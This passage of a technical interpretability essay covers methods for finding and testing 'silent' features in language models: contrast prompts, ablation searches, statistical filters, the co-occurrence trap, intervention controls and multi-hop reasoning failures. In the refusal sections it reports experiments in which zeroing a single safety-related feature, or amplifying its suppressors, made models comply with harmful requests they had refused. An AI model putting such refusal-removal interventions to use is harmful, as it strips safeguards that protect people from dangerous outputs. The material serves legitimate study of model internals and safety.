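The simplest method is to write a second prompt that differs from the first in the respect we think matters, and on which the model behaves as we expected. We run the dictionary on both prompts and take as candidates the features that fire on the second but not on the first. We can then rank them by their influence on the output in the second prompt's attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they found the suppressed features in Haiku this way, by comparing questions about known and unknown people, and they expect the method to be central to many future analyses.

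*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing one attribution graph takes a few seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Reading the graphs takes longer, and an experienced researcher may need about two hours for each. The two prompts should have the same structure, because otherwise a feature may seem to be missing when it has only moved to another token.

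Birardi and Paulo's experiments suggest that features found on a second prompt can matter a lot. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing a given city, then weakened the features for that city, state and capital and strengthened those they had found on the same question about Dallas. Most of the Dallas features were presumably silent on the original prompt. For 40 of the 49 other states, at least one of the several combinations they tried changed the answer to Austin. Random features never did this. When they chose features by their influence in the graphs, regardless of meaning, at most 6 of the 49 answers changed.

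The last result is a reason not to rank candidates by influence alone. But this control did not exclude features active on both prompts, as a contrast pair would, so it may understate how well ranking by influence works. The interventions were also strong, with a default factor of 20 for the added features, so they show only that the silent features could change the answer.

A contrast pair can't reveal a feature that was silent on both prompts. It also can't show whether a difference matters or just comes from the new wording. Using several comparison prompts helps with the second problem, because accidental differences are unlikely to appear in all of them. Birardi and Paulo already run four or five varied prompts for each original, although they use them to interpret features in the original graph. The same runs could provide a list of features that fire on most of the variations but not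 on the original.

### One ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues wanted a method that does not require a comparison prompt, so they suggested switching off active features and looking for silent features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. They proposed this in a single sentence and reported no results.

The search would take one prompt and return a list of pairs, each with a silent feature and the active feature that keeps it silent. If we hold attention fixed and ignore indirect effects, we don't need to run the model again. Switching off a suppressor removes its edge from the target's pre-activation, so the target fires if the edge is larger in magnitude than the shortfall. In the earlier worked example, the "can't answer" feature had a shortfall of 2.0 and the known-entity feature contributed −3.0, so the search would find this pair.

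For a Gemma prompt with 5,000 active features, we would have to compute up to 12.5 billion edges to cover every possible target at one token position. Each edge is only a product of vectors, so it is quick to compute. Checking the results in the real model would take up to 5,000 more runs, one for each active feature, and would include the indirect effects.

Testing one source at a time misses changes that work only together. If two known-entity features each contributed −1.5 in the example, removing either one alone would leave the target silent. Such cases are likely to be common, because the real suppressors in Haiku are groups of features. Testing every pair of 5,000 features would take about 12.5 million tests, and testing larger groups is infeasible unless we first combine features with similar meanings.

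If we removed all the inhibition at once and listed every feature that would then fire, the list would include far too many features. Suppose 1,000 active features each contribute either +0.1 or −0.1 to a target at random, and the target's threshold is 10. The positive contributions add up to about 50 and the negative ones to about −50, so they nearly cancel and the target is silent. Its drive is still five times the threshold, which meets our definition of a suppressed feature even though nothing in the prompt is closely related to it. The definition works for a feature we already have reason to examine, but it is a poor filter for millions of features. Requiring one strong suppressor, or a small group of suppressors with a common meaning, excludes most of these accidental cases.

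Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, carried out a related test. Their model has one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, and their transcoder has 4,096 features. They removed the contribution of one weight at a time and measured the change in the target feature's activation,

Δf = f − JumpReLU(h − s × w),

where f is the feature's actual activation, h is its pre-activation, s is the activity of the source and w is the weight. If a negative weight was keeping the feature silent, f is 0 and the second term is positive, so the formula records that the feature would have fired.

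One feature fires strongly on newlines in code and only weakly on a few other whitespace tokens. Both kinds of token receive similar amounts of input through attention, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, so it needs much more input from attention to fire on them. The inputs from position in the text arrive by two routes that nearly cancel, so someone who looked only at the largest positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

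The researchers' method differs somewhat from the one Ameisen and colleagues proposed. With only one layer of features, the researchers had no earlier feature to switch off, so they removed inputs from tokens. They also averaged the effects over about 537 million tokens to score each weight, instead of listing the silent features on one prompt. They say their scores don't scale well to the largest models, but much of the computation comes from covering every weight over a large body of text, which a search on one prompt would avoid.

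### Statistical filters

Silent features can be chosen by their usual activity across many prompts rather than by a single comparison. Swain and Dutta chose the features for their suppression score this way. They ran each model on 86,157 prompts, had another language model label the responses, and recorded the 100 most active features on each prompt. They then looked for features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones.

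Two simple ways of ranking features failed on Gemma-2-2B. Ranking them by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on harmless ones put general-purpose features at the top. One of these fired on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of harmless ones, with almost the same strength on both. Ranking by the difference in strength favored features that fired too rarely, with each of the top 50 firing on only one to three refused prompts.

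Swain and Dutta therefore combined frequency and strength. A feature's mass on a group of prompts is

M = ā × N,

where N is the number of prompts in the group on which the feature is active and ā is its average activation on those prompts. They applied the following steps to Qwen3-8B, whose transcoders have about 5.9 million features.

| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| Active on at least one prompt | 35,831 |
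| Active on at least 10 refused prompts | 3,015 |
| More mass on refused than on harmless prompts | 1,670 |
| At least 1.5 times as much mass on refused prompts | 1,080 |
| The 50 highest values of Cohen's d | 50 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the average activations on the two groups divided by their typical spread, so it is larger for features that differ consistently. The third step is redundant because any feature that passes the fourth also passes the third.

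The filter takes less than a minute once the activations are available. Testing the candidates by switching them off takes much longer, at about 12 minutes per feature on one high-end chip, or 10 hours for 50 features and about 135 years for the whole dictionary. Of the 50 candidates, 42 affected at least one refusal.

This is a good success rate, but the last step probably discards many useful features. Cohen's d did not predict how much a feature mattered. On Gemma-2-2B, the feature ranked 41st of the 50 reversed 79% of the refusals in its test, and the 49th reversed 65%. There is no obvious reason why features just outside the top 50 should matter less. Testing all 1,080 on Qwen3-8B would take nine days on one chip, which seems worth doing at least once.

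The mass also depends on the number of prompts in each group. Gemma-2-2B had 43,095 harmless prompts and 19,739 refused ones, so a feature needed about 3.3 times as much mass per refused prompt as per harmless prompt to pass the 1.5 rule. On Qwen3-8B, where the groups were of similar size, it needed 1.6 times as much. Dividing each group's mass by its number of prompts would make the rule equally strict for both models.

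To use such a filter on a particular silence, we would take the features that usually fire on refused requests and check which of them were silent on a harmful request that the model answered. This defines "expected" statistically. We may find features this way that nobody had thought of, but we first have to choose a behaviour and label thousands of examples of it. The filter also misses features that never fire and those that are never among the 100 most active.

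### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

We could look for inhibition without running prompts by examining the weights between features. Dunefsky and colleagues derived fixed weights for features at the same token position. For a cross-layer transcoder, we add up the source's decoders for all the layers in between, then take the dot product with the target's encoder. If the weight is large and negative, the source would inhibit the target whenever the source fires. Given a prompt, we could follow these weights from its active features to the silent features that the active ones might be suppressing.

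Listing the weights into one feature is quick, but the number of weights in the whole dictionary grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 2.5 million features has about 3 trillion possible connections from earlier features to later ones, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) worry in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that dictionaries may eventually need billions of features. The weights between features also leave out any influence that travels through attention.

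A greater problem is that many large weights are meaningless. They result from the interference between unrelated features described earlier, and Olah and colleagues call them interference weights. For example, in Turner and colleagues' small model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

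One remedy is to reduce the weight between features that seldom fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight V from source s to target t by a measure of joint activity,

V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is the average over many tokens. Large weights between features that never meet then disappear, and the remaining connections are much easier to interpret. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, the result can differ a lot from the original weights and depends on the texts used for the average.

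### The co-occurrence trap

This remedy deletes the weights we are looking for. If one feature strongly inhibits another, the two never fire together, so their joint activity is zero. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem but have no solution.

The table shows an invented example with 10,000 prompts and three possible sources of inhibition for the same target. To keep the arithmetic simple, every active feature has an activation of 1.

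| | Strong inhibitor | Weak inhibitor | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to the target | −3.0 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Both fire | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Only the source fires | 4,000 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Only the target fires | 5,000 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Neither fires | 1,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| Weight after filtering | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Target newly fires if we remove the source's contribution | 3,500 | 200 | 0 |

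The strong inhibitor could be a known-entity feature that silences a "can't answer" feature on 3,500 prompts, yet the filter reduces its weight to zero. The weak inhibitor silences the "can't answer" feature on only 200 prompts, but it keeps part of its weight because the two often fire together.

We could find the strong inhibitor by searching for features that fire with the target less often than chance predicts, but the search would also return the unrelated feature, which has the same counts. If either feature's activity were independent of the target's, it would fire with the target on about 2,000 prompts, but the observed count is zero for both. The unrelated feature may respond to a topic that never comes up in the same text as the target's topic, in which case the target would have been silent anyway.

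Such pairs probably exist in real models. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that never occurred together, and some of the weights between the sets were very large and negative. This model sets negative outputs to zero, so a negative input to an output that should be zero does no harm. Training therefore does little to remove these weights, even if they prevent nothing.

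The test in the last row of the table does separate the two cases. On each prompt where the source fires, we remove its contribution and check whether the target turns on. This applies the one-ablation test to many prompts, and Turner and colleagues' formula for Δf does the same for a single weight. They adopted it because the usual approximation assigns no effect to a weight whose target is silent. We need to run the test only where the source is active, which saves a great deal of computation.

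A weaker form of the trap remains in the way they score weights that act directly on the output. For these, they estimate a weight's effect from the probability p of the token it acts on, as

½ × w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)].

If a negative weight makes a token very unlikely, p is close to zero and so is the score. Suppose a token would have a probability of 50% without the weight, and the weight lowers its logit by 5. The probability falls to 0.7%, but the formula gives only about an eighth of the true change in the output distribution. This may be why the negative weights from features to logits were the only group for which removing the lowest-scoring weights first did not work better than removing the smallest ones first.

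### Finding a silence nobody suspected

Contrast pairs can reveal features we didn't suspect, but we have to guess which change to the prompt matters. Someone who never thinks to compare a known name with an unknown one won't find the "can't answer" features this way. A statistical filter has a similar limit, since it searches only for features connected with the behaviour we chose to label. We can examine the weights between features without making such a choice, but they contain so many accidental connections that we need prompts to sort them out.

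The one-ablation search comes closest to finding a silent feature that nobody suspected, because it needs only the prompt and a list of active features. We would still need to check its results against the output, and a comparison prompt could then show whether the feature fires under ordinary conditions. However, the search can only find suppressed features. An undriven feature may represent a missing step in the model's reasoning or have nothing to do with the question, and we can't tell which from the activity on that one prompt. To find the missing step, we have to think of a prompt on which the model performs it.

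## Testing whether the silence changed the output

We could make two claims about a candidate feature's silence. The counterfactual claim is that the output would have been different if the feature had fired. The explanatory claim is that the model gave this output because the feature was silent. A single intervention can often establish the counterfactual claim, but establishing the explanatory claim takes considerably more work.

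### What an explanation needs

In the earlier worked example, a "can't answer" feature was silent on a question about a well-known person but fired at 2.0 once we stopped a known-entity feature from inhibiting it. Suppose each unit of its activation adds 1.5 to the logit of the token that begins an apology. While the feature is silent, this logit is 2.5 and the logit of the answer is 4.0. If the feature fires at 2.0, the apology's logit rises by 3.0 to 5.5. Considering only these two tokens, the probability of the apology rises from 18% to 82%.

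This establishes the counterfactual claim for an activation of 2.0, but whether the silence explains the answer depends partly on whether 2.0 is a realistic value. If the answer's logit were 6.0 instead, an activation of 2.0 would raise the apology's probability to only 38%, and the feature would need to exceed 2.33 to make the apology more likely than the answer. Forcing the feature to 10 would still produce an apology, but that would not explain why the model answered if the feature never gets that high.

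The feature also has to have had a realistic way to fire. Activating a feature for French text, even at its usual strength, might turn an English answer into a French one. But the feature would normally have fired only if the user had written in French, so the language of the question explains the English answer better than the feature's silence does. By contrast, the "can't answer" feature would have fired if the model hadn't recognised the name, which happens on similar questions.

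Finally, the feature's silence explains the output only if no other cause would have produced the same output had the feature fired. Suppose a later layer cancels any apology when the model recognises the name. If we turned on the "can't answer" feature but held the later layers fixed, the model would apologise. If we let the later layers respond, that layer would cancel the apology and the model would still answer. Holding the later layers fixed would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature's silence explained the answer.

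### Why gradients miss the effect

Researchers often estimate how much an internal value matters from its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features, but any gradient that passes through a silent feature is zero.

Let k be the activation of the known-entity feature and L the logit of the apology. The known-entity feature influences L through the "can't answer" feature, which has a pre-activation h and an activation a. By the chain rule,

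dL/dk = dL/da × da/dh × dh/dk = 1.5 × 0 × w,

where w is the strength of the inhibitory connection. The middle factor is zero because a stays at 0 however h changes below the threshold. The estimated effect of removing the known-entity feature is therefore zero, while actually removing it raises the logit by 3.0.

The gradient is correct for small changes. Weakening the known-entity feature by a tenth does nothing, because it has to lose more than two thirds of its effect before the "can't answer" feature fires. But the gradient contains no information about what happens beyond that threshold.

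Attribution graphs have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the logits, which they compute by multiplying the edges along each path and adding up the paths. A silent feature has no influence because its outgoing edges are zero. If we added one to a graph by hand, pruning would delete it unless we made an exception.

Only the middle factor in the chain rule, da/dh, causes the difficulty. The connection strength w gives the inhibitor's effect on the pre-activation h, and dL/da gives the effect of each unit of activation on the output. We can therefore calculate the change in activation across the threshold exactly and use gradients for the rest. Removing the inhibition raises h from −1.0 to 2.0, which raises a from 0 to 2.0, and multiplying by dL/da, which is 1.5, gives the correct output increase of 3.0. In a real model, this multiplication is an approximation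 because the later layers are not linear.

### Three ways to turn the feature on

To measure the effect, we have to run the model with the feature on, and the simplest way is to force it on. We choose a token position and an activation value, then run the model up to the feature's layer. At the chosen position, we add the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by the activation value, to the layer's output. Then we run the rest of the model.

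Trying several values lets us find the smallest one that changes the output and compare it with the activations that the feature reaches on ordinary text. In our example, the apology becomes more likely than the answer at any activation above 1.0. The feature's threshold is also 1.0, so if the feature had fired at all, the apology would have been the more likely token.

Forcing the feature to fire works even if we don't know why it was silent, but it may create a state that never occurs naturally. The known-entity feature would still be fully active while the "can't answer" feature was firing, and the later layers may never have been trained on this combination.

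For a suppressed feature, we can instead remove the suppressors. We set them to zero, because negative values would push the target up as well as remove the suppression, and let the model recompute everything that follows. The target then fires at whatever value the remaining contributions produce, so we don't have to choose one.

Suppressors usually affect other things too, which makes the result of removing one harder to interpret. Suppose the known-entity feature also adds 1.0 to the answer's logit. Removing it would then make the apology more likely in two ways, by letting the suppressed feature fire and by lowering the answer's logit. We need four runs to separate these effects.

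| Known-entity feature | "Can't answer" feature | Apology logit | Answer logit | Probability of apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | 2.5 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Active | Forced to 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Removed | Held at 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Removed | Fires at 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 92% |

Removing the known-entity feature raises the apology to 38% even when we hold the "can't answer" feature at zero, so the "can't answer" feature doesn't account for the whole rise from 18% to 92%. We would miss this if we compared only the top and bottom rows.

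The remaining option is patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another. We run the model on a comparison prompt about an unknown person and record the feature's activation at the last token of the question, which is 3.5. We then run the prompt about the well-known person and set the feature to 3.5 at the matching token. The apology's logit rises to 7.75 and its probability to 98%.

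The model did produce the patched value, but it may still be too high for this prompt, because 1.5 of the 3.5 pre-activation came from the unfamiliar name, which this prompt does not contain. If the answer's logit is 6.0 and the known-entity feature has no effect on it, patching would make the apology likelier than the answer, at 85%, while removing the suppressor would leave the apology at 38%. Removing the inhibition alone would then not change which token is likelier, and the feature would also need some of the input that came from the unfamiliar name.

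Patching also works in the opposite direction. We take the prompt about the unknown person, on which the model apologises, and set the "can't answer" feature to zero. If the model now makes up an answer, the feature was necessary for the apology. If patching the feature into the other prompt also produces an apology, the two results together are good evidence that the change of name affects the output through this feature, and more convincing than either result alone.

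### Scoring many features at once

Patching takes one run for each feature, which is slow if thousands of features differ between two prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a faster approximation called attribution patching. They call the prompt they want to explain the clean prompt and the comparison prompt the patch prompt. If m is some measure of the output, the effect of patching a feature is

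effect = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt),

and attribution patching estimates it by

effect ≈ dm/da × (a_patch − a_clean),

with the derivative taken on the clean prompt.

In one of their examples, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the patch prompt is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for plural subjects would be silent on the clean prompt, so a_clean would be 0 and the score would be the derivative times the feature's activation on "The teachers". The derivative is with respect to the feature's activation, so it does not pass through the feature's threshold and the score can be non-zero. In our worked example, the estimate is 1.5 × (3.5 − 0) = 5.25, which equals the increase we found by patching.

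Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every feature. The scores cover both features that fire only on the patch prompt and features that fire only on the clean one, so we can compare the effect of adding a missing feature with that of removing an active one.

This depends on having a second prompt. When Marks and colleagues have only one, they replace a_patch with zero to estimate the effect of switching each feature off. A silent feature is already at zero, so its score is zero regardless of what effect firing would have had. We could use the feature's average activation over many texts instead, but for a feature that fires at 5 on one token in a thousand, the average is only 0.005.

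"Sparse Feature Circuits" found that attribution patching was accurate for most features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. The paper therefore used integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the derivative at ten points between the clean and patch values.

Integrated gradients can also help when one silent feature acts through another. Suppose we compute the derivatives in a stand-in model made of transcoders, where a later feature activates once the "can't answer" feature exceeds 2.0. The derivative on the clean prompt misses this path completely because the later feature is silent there. The later feature is active at five of the ten points between 0 and 3.5, so integrated gradients would capture some of its effect, but they would still miss its jump from zero to its threshold.

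The choice of m also affects the accuracy. If we used the probability of the apology as m, attribution patching would predict a rise of 45 percentage points when the feature fires at 2.0, but the true rise is 64. Marks and colleagues use a difference in log probabilities, which avoids this error because it equals the difference between the two logits. I would still use these scores only to shortlist features, and then test those features with real interventions.

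### How strong the intervention has to be

A realistic activation is often too weak to change the output. When Ameisen and colleagues turned on features that had been silent on a prompt, they often set the activations well above typical levels. They suspect that the features play the expected role but the interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

One reason may be that several features contribute to the same effect. The graph for the acronym "NDAG" covers a prompt where the model has to add "DAG" to "N". The group that promotes "D" as the first added letter contains six features, while the group that promotes "A" as the second contains only one. Reversing the sign of the "A" feature hardly changed the output, and the researchers had to multiply it by −5 to see an effect. If a silent feature belongs to a group like the one for "D", turning on the whole group at typical strengths would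 be more realistic than turning on one member at several times its usual strength.

Birardi and Paulo also needed strong interventions when they replaced one answer with another in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the contributions of the added features by a factor M, whose successful values clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Their default of 20 was often too high. When they tried to make the model say "Oklahoma City", M = 20 typically produced a fragment of programming code followed by a statement about Tulsa. Reducing M to 5 gave the right answer in 37 of 42 such cases. A strong intervention may therefore fail because it damaged the output, even if the features are relevant.

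When a feature changes the output only at five times its usual activation, the result is hard to interpret. The feature's silence may not have been enough to explain the output. Or the dictionary may split the missing concept among several features and an error term, and we restored only one of them.

To distinguish these possibilities, we could patch in the layer's entire output from the comparison prompt, including anything the dictionary didn't capture. If this changes the output but the feature at its natural strength doesn't, the feature is at most part of the explanation. We could then measure its share. If the full patch raises the apology's logit relative to the answer's by 6.0 and the feature alone raises it by 3.0, the feature accounts for about half of the effect at that layer.

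### Effects that are guaranteed in advance

Some intervention results follow from the intervention's design and don't test anything. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on another is an example. If we hold attention fixed, this effect depends only on fixed connections between the two features, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm the edge between them in the graph.

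The way the researchers intervene makes this test stronger. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to many layers. Adding its decoder vectors one layer at a time during a run could count its effect twice, because a later layer may already be responding to what was added earlier. The researchers therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them at those values, a method they call constrained patching. Nothing inside the range can respond to the intervention. If the range ends where the target feature takes its input, the direct effect is guaranteed.

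Ameisen and colleagues also describe an alternative to constrained patching, called iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. But it encodes and decodes the activity repeatedly, and the errors can build up. They prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph.

When we turn on a silent feature, the informative effects are those beyond the features it directly activates. Suppose we think the "can't answer" feature activates an apologising feature, which then activates features that promote "I apologize". Turning on the "can't answer" feature is almost certain to raise the apologising feature, so we test our explanation by checking whether the later features and the output also change as expected.

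Ameisen and colleagues switched off active features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects on other features. This is only limited support for predictions about silent features. They divided each effect by the affected feature's original activation, which is impossible if that feature was silent, and they ignored whether the effect was positive or negative. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well a graph predicts which silent features will turn on, or whether a newly active feature will increase or decrease the activity of others.

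Another of their tests is closer to what we need because it allowed new features to become active. They intervened in the same way on the stand-in model and the real model and compared the effects. One layer after the intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement fell over later layers. The size of the effects in the stand-in model was often badly wrong even when their direction was roughly right. I would therefore trust the graph more for the direction in which a restored feature pushes the output than for whether the push is large enough to change the answer.

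### Backup and overdetermination

If we turn the feature on and the output stays the same, the feature's silence may still have mattered, because other parts of the model may have compensated. Ameisen et al. and Kamath et al. both raise this possibility.

Later layers can cancel part of an intervention's effect. We can check for this by running the intervention twice, once with the later features and attention patterns frozen at their original values and once with everything free to change. Suppose turning on the "can't answer" feature raises the apology's logit by 3.0 in the frozen run but only by 0.5 in the free one, because the later layers cancelled most of the effect. The frozen run shows what the feature contributes. The free run matters more for explaining what the feature's silence did to the output, because it is closer to what would have happened if the feature had fired.

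The free run can also mislead. Later layers may be compensating only because we created an unnatural combination of features, and they might not have done so if the feature had fired in the ordinary way. Removing the suppressors or changing the prompt gives a more natural combination, so it is worth checking whether the compensation still occurs under those conditions.

In overdetermination, two or more causes are already present and each is enough to produce the output, whereas backup components become active in response to a change. For example, a model might decline to answer only when two features fire together. If both are silent, turning on either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither silence mattered, although together they explain why the model answered.

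Ameisen and colleagues note that, for active features, a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly depend on it, because models often use several mechanisms in parallel. But in that case we should describe the mechanism as one contributor and not say that the model would have behaved differently without it.

Switching features off can give an equally incomplete picture. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour could return while the features used to suppress it stayed near their clamped values. A feature can therefore influence a behaviour that the model can also produce by other means.

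### Removing is easier than restoring

We usually test a silence by trying to restore something, which tends to be harder than removing it. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions to swap one answer for another, using state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters. The table gives the share of swaps in which the new answer appeared. For each swap, they used the best result from several settings, both for their chosen features and for random ones.

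| Question | Swaps | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features almost never produced the intended answer, but in three of the four kinds of question they suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did. This makes sense because almost any large disturbance can stop a model from giving a particular answer, while few will make it give a specific different one. A drop in the original output's probability is therefore, by itself, little evidence that an intervention restored what was missing.

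The gap between 72.8% for capitals and 18.9% for painters also shows that features often fail even when they seem to have the right meaning. In one failed swap, the features restored the right state but not the right fact about it, and the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the failures in the weaker domains came from their way of grouping features, the attribution graphs or the dictionary.

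Swain and Dutta found a similar asymmetry in how models refuse harmful requests. On prompts that a model had refused, setting a single feature to zero made it comply in up to 82.5% of trials. When they multiplied a feature's suppressors by eight, the model complied in 29% of trials, compared with 5% for random active features from the same layers. On prompts that the model had answered, they tried the reverse, either weakening the suppressors or, in a separate test, restoring the feature to its activation on the refused version of the prompt. Neither often made the model refuse.

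They conclude that refusal is spread over several features. This could produce both results if, for example, three features each contribute 2.0 to refusing and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5.0.

| State of the three features | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All at 2.0 | 6.0 | Refuses |
| One set to zero | 4.0 | Complies |
| All weakened to 0.5 | 1.5 | Complies |
| One restored to 2.0 | 3.0 | Complies |
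| Two restored to 2.0 | 4.5 | Complies |
| All three restored to 2.0 | 6.0 | Refuses |

Removing any one of the three features makes the model comply, but once all three are weak, restoring one or two isn't enough to make it refuse. The model complied because all three were weak, though weakness in any one would have been enough. Restoring the features one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

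Another possible explanation is that the different wording of the answered prompts activated features that promote compliance. Restoring one refusal feature might then fail because those features counteract it. We could test this by restoring larger and larger groups of refusal features. If restoring all of them doesn't bring back the refusal, something other than weak refusal features must be helping the model to comply.

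A similar caution applies to the experiments that amplify suppressors. Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is enough to make a model comply. But the suppressors may also promote compliance directly, just as the known-entity feature in our table raised the logit of the answer. The random features don't rule this out, because they may have no connection with compliance. A better check is to amplify the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its original activation. If the model still complied equally often, suppression of the safety feature would not be responsible.

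### Controls

The most important control is to repeat the intervention with other features. Birardi and Paulo matched their random feature sets to the chosen ones by size and distribution over layers, and excluded features related to the concepts they were testing. For a silent feature, I would use other silent features as controls and turn each on at its own typical strength. If many of them also turn the answer into an apology, the effect isn't specific to the "can't answer" feature.

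The random features should get the same search over strengths and settings as the chosen ones. For the questions about company founders, searching for a better strength raised the success of the random features by 6.1 percentage points, to 7.6%. If only the chosen features were searched, some successes due to luck would be mistaken for a real effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable for exploring a mechanism but exaggerates the effect unless the controls get the same choice.

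We can also keep the features the same and change only their assigned roles. Birardi and Paulo tried this with a small set of features hand-picked for the question about Dallas. The set changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states when the labels were correct, but for none when they were shuffled so that the wrong features stood for the city, the state and the capital. The set therefore probably didn't work merely because it contained powerful features.

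Researchers should choose the measure of success before looking at the results and try it on more than one kind of question. For questions about state capitals, Birardi and Paulo first took it as a good sign if the new answer's logit ever rose above its original level. In one group of swaps where both answers had initially become less likely, this happened in 92% of cases with the chosen features and 29% with random ones. For questions about authors, the figures were 92% and 89%, so the measure hardly distinguished chosen features from random ones.

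We should also let the model finish its reply before concluding that it would have declined. A higher probability for "I apologize" is a useful first result, but the small model in Kazei's experiments completed only about a third of the refusals it began.

Finally, we need to repeat the test on prompts that we did not use to choose the feature or its strength, and report how often activating the feature restores the missing behaviour. We should set the activation on each new prompt without looking at the output, for example by taking it from a matching comparison prompt. If the feature restores the behaviour on some prompts but has no effect on others where it was equally silent, its silence explains the output only in the first group. For the second, we have to look for another cause or for other features that were silent at the same time.

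## When a model fails to connect two facts

A model may have learned two facts and still fail to connect them. Often the feature for the missing step is silent because nothing activates it, so there is no suppressor to find. We first have to work out which step is missing and where it should have happened. We can use an example in which the model does connect the facts to decide where to look.

### From Dallas to Austin

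Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin. Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, is the bridge between the two hops.

In Haiku's attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both hops alongside shortcuts that skip Texas, much as in the Gemma 2 graph described earlier.

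When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. In a more informative test, they replaced the bridge, Texas, with California. They identified the California features by asking the same question about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then activated those features and inhibited the Texas ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The second hop therefore uses whatever bridge is active, although bridges that were not U.S. states sometimes needed stronger activation.

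In 2026, Anthropic reported a similar result for a part of Claude's internal activity it calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. This suggests a way to check which hop failed. If the model gives the right currency but the wrong capital, the first hop probably works and the fault is in the second.

### Where the chain can break

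Suppose a model can name the state Dallas is in and the capital of Texas, but gets the two-hop question "What is the capital of the state Dallas is in?" wrong. The fault is likely in one of five places.

| What went wrong | What we would see inside the model |
|---|---|
| The model never retrieved the bridge | Texas features are silent at every token |
| It retrieved the bridge too late | Texas features fire, but only in later layers than on questions the model gets right |
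| Attention did not carry the bridge | Texas features fire at "Dallas", but contribute nothing at the last token |
| A shortcut won | Another path, such as one from Dallas directly to "Houston", contributes more to the output |
| The model never learned the link | Texas features fire early enough and in the right place, but the "Austin" features get no input from them |

The five cases can look alike because the "Austin" features may be silent in all of them. To narrow down the cause, we could turn on the Texas features at the last token, at a strength they reach on a question the model answers, and repeat this in different layers. If "Austin" appears only when we intervene in an early layer, the bridge probably came too late. If it appears after interventions in most layers, the second hop works and the bridge was missing from the last token. We can then check whether the Texas features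 fired at "Dallas". If no intervention produces "Austin", a shortcut or a missing link is more likely.

### How often small models fail

Failures of this kind are common in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains, such as Mona Lisa to Leonardo to Italy. The models correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about each single hop, but only 11 to 14 of the two-hop questions. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge as the answer, for instance "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Such an answer suggests that the first hop worked.

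*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two somewhat larger models on a public set of questions with two to four hops. We can calculate from its counts how often the models answered correctly when they knew every fact involved.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Models can also fail to connect two facts that are both in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which research models with up to 8 billion parameters had to answer a two-hop question. Three sentences each state a person's birth year, three each say that two people were born in the same year, and the seventh asks the question. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers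 added 500 tokens of background text.

These models answered without writing out intermediate steps. A model that first writes "Texas" has a much easier task, because the bridge is then a token in its input and the second hop can start from the first layer. These figures don't measure how often the largest current models fail.

### Was the bridge retrieved?

Researchers can look for the bridge in several ways, and failing to find it with one of them may mean little. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into logits to show which tokens it promotes. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) applied the lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could answer. Where the text stated the answer, the lens ranked it among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. At the position where the answer should have served as a bridge, the lens ranked it that high for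 at most 0.1% of the facts in layers 8 to 26. The residual stream can evidently represent John Lennon without promoting "John" as the next token.

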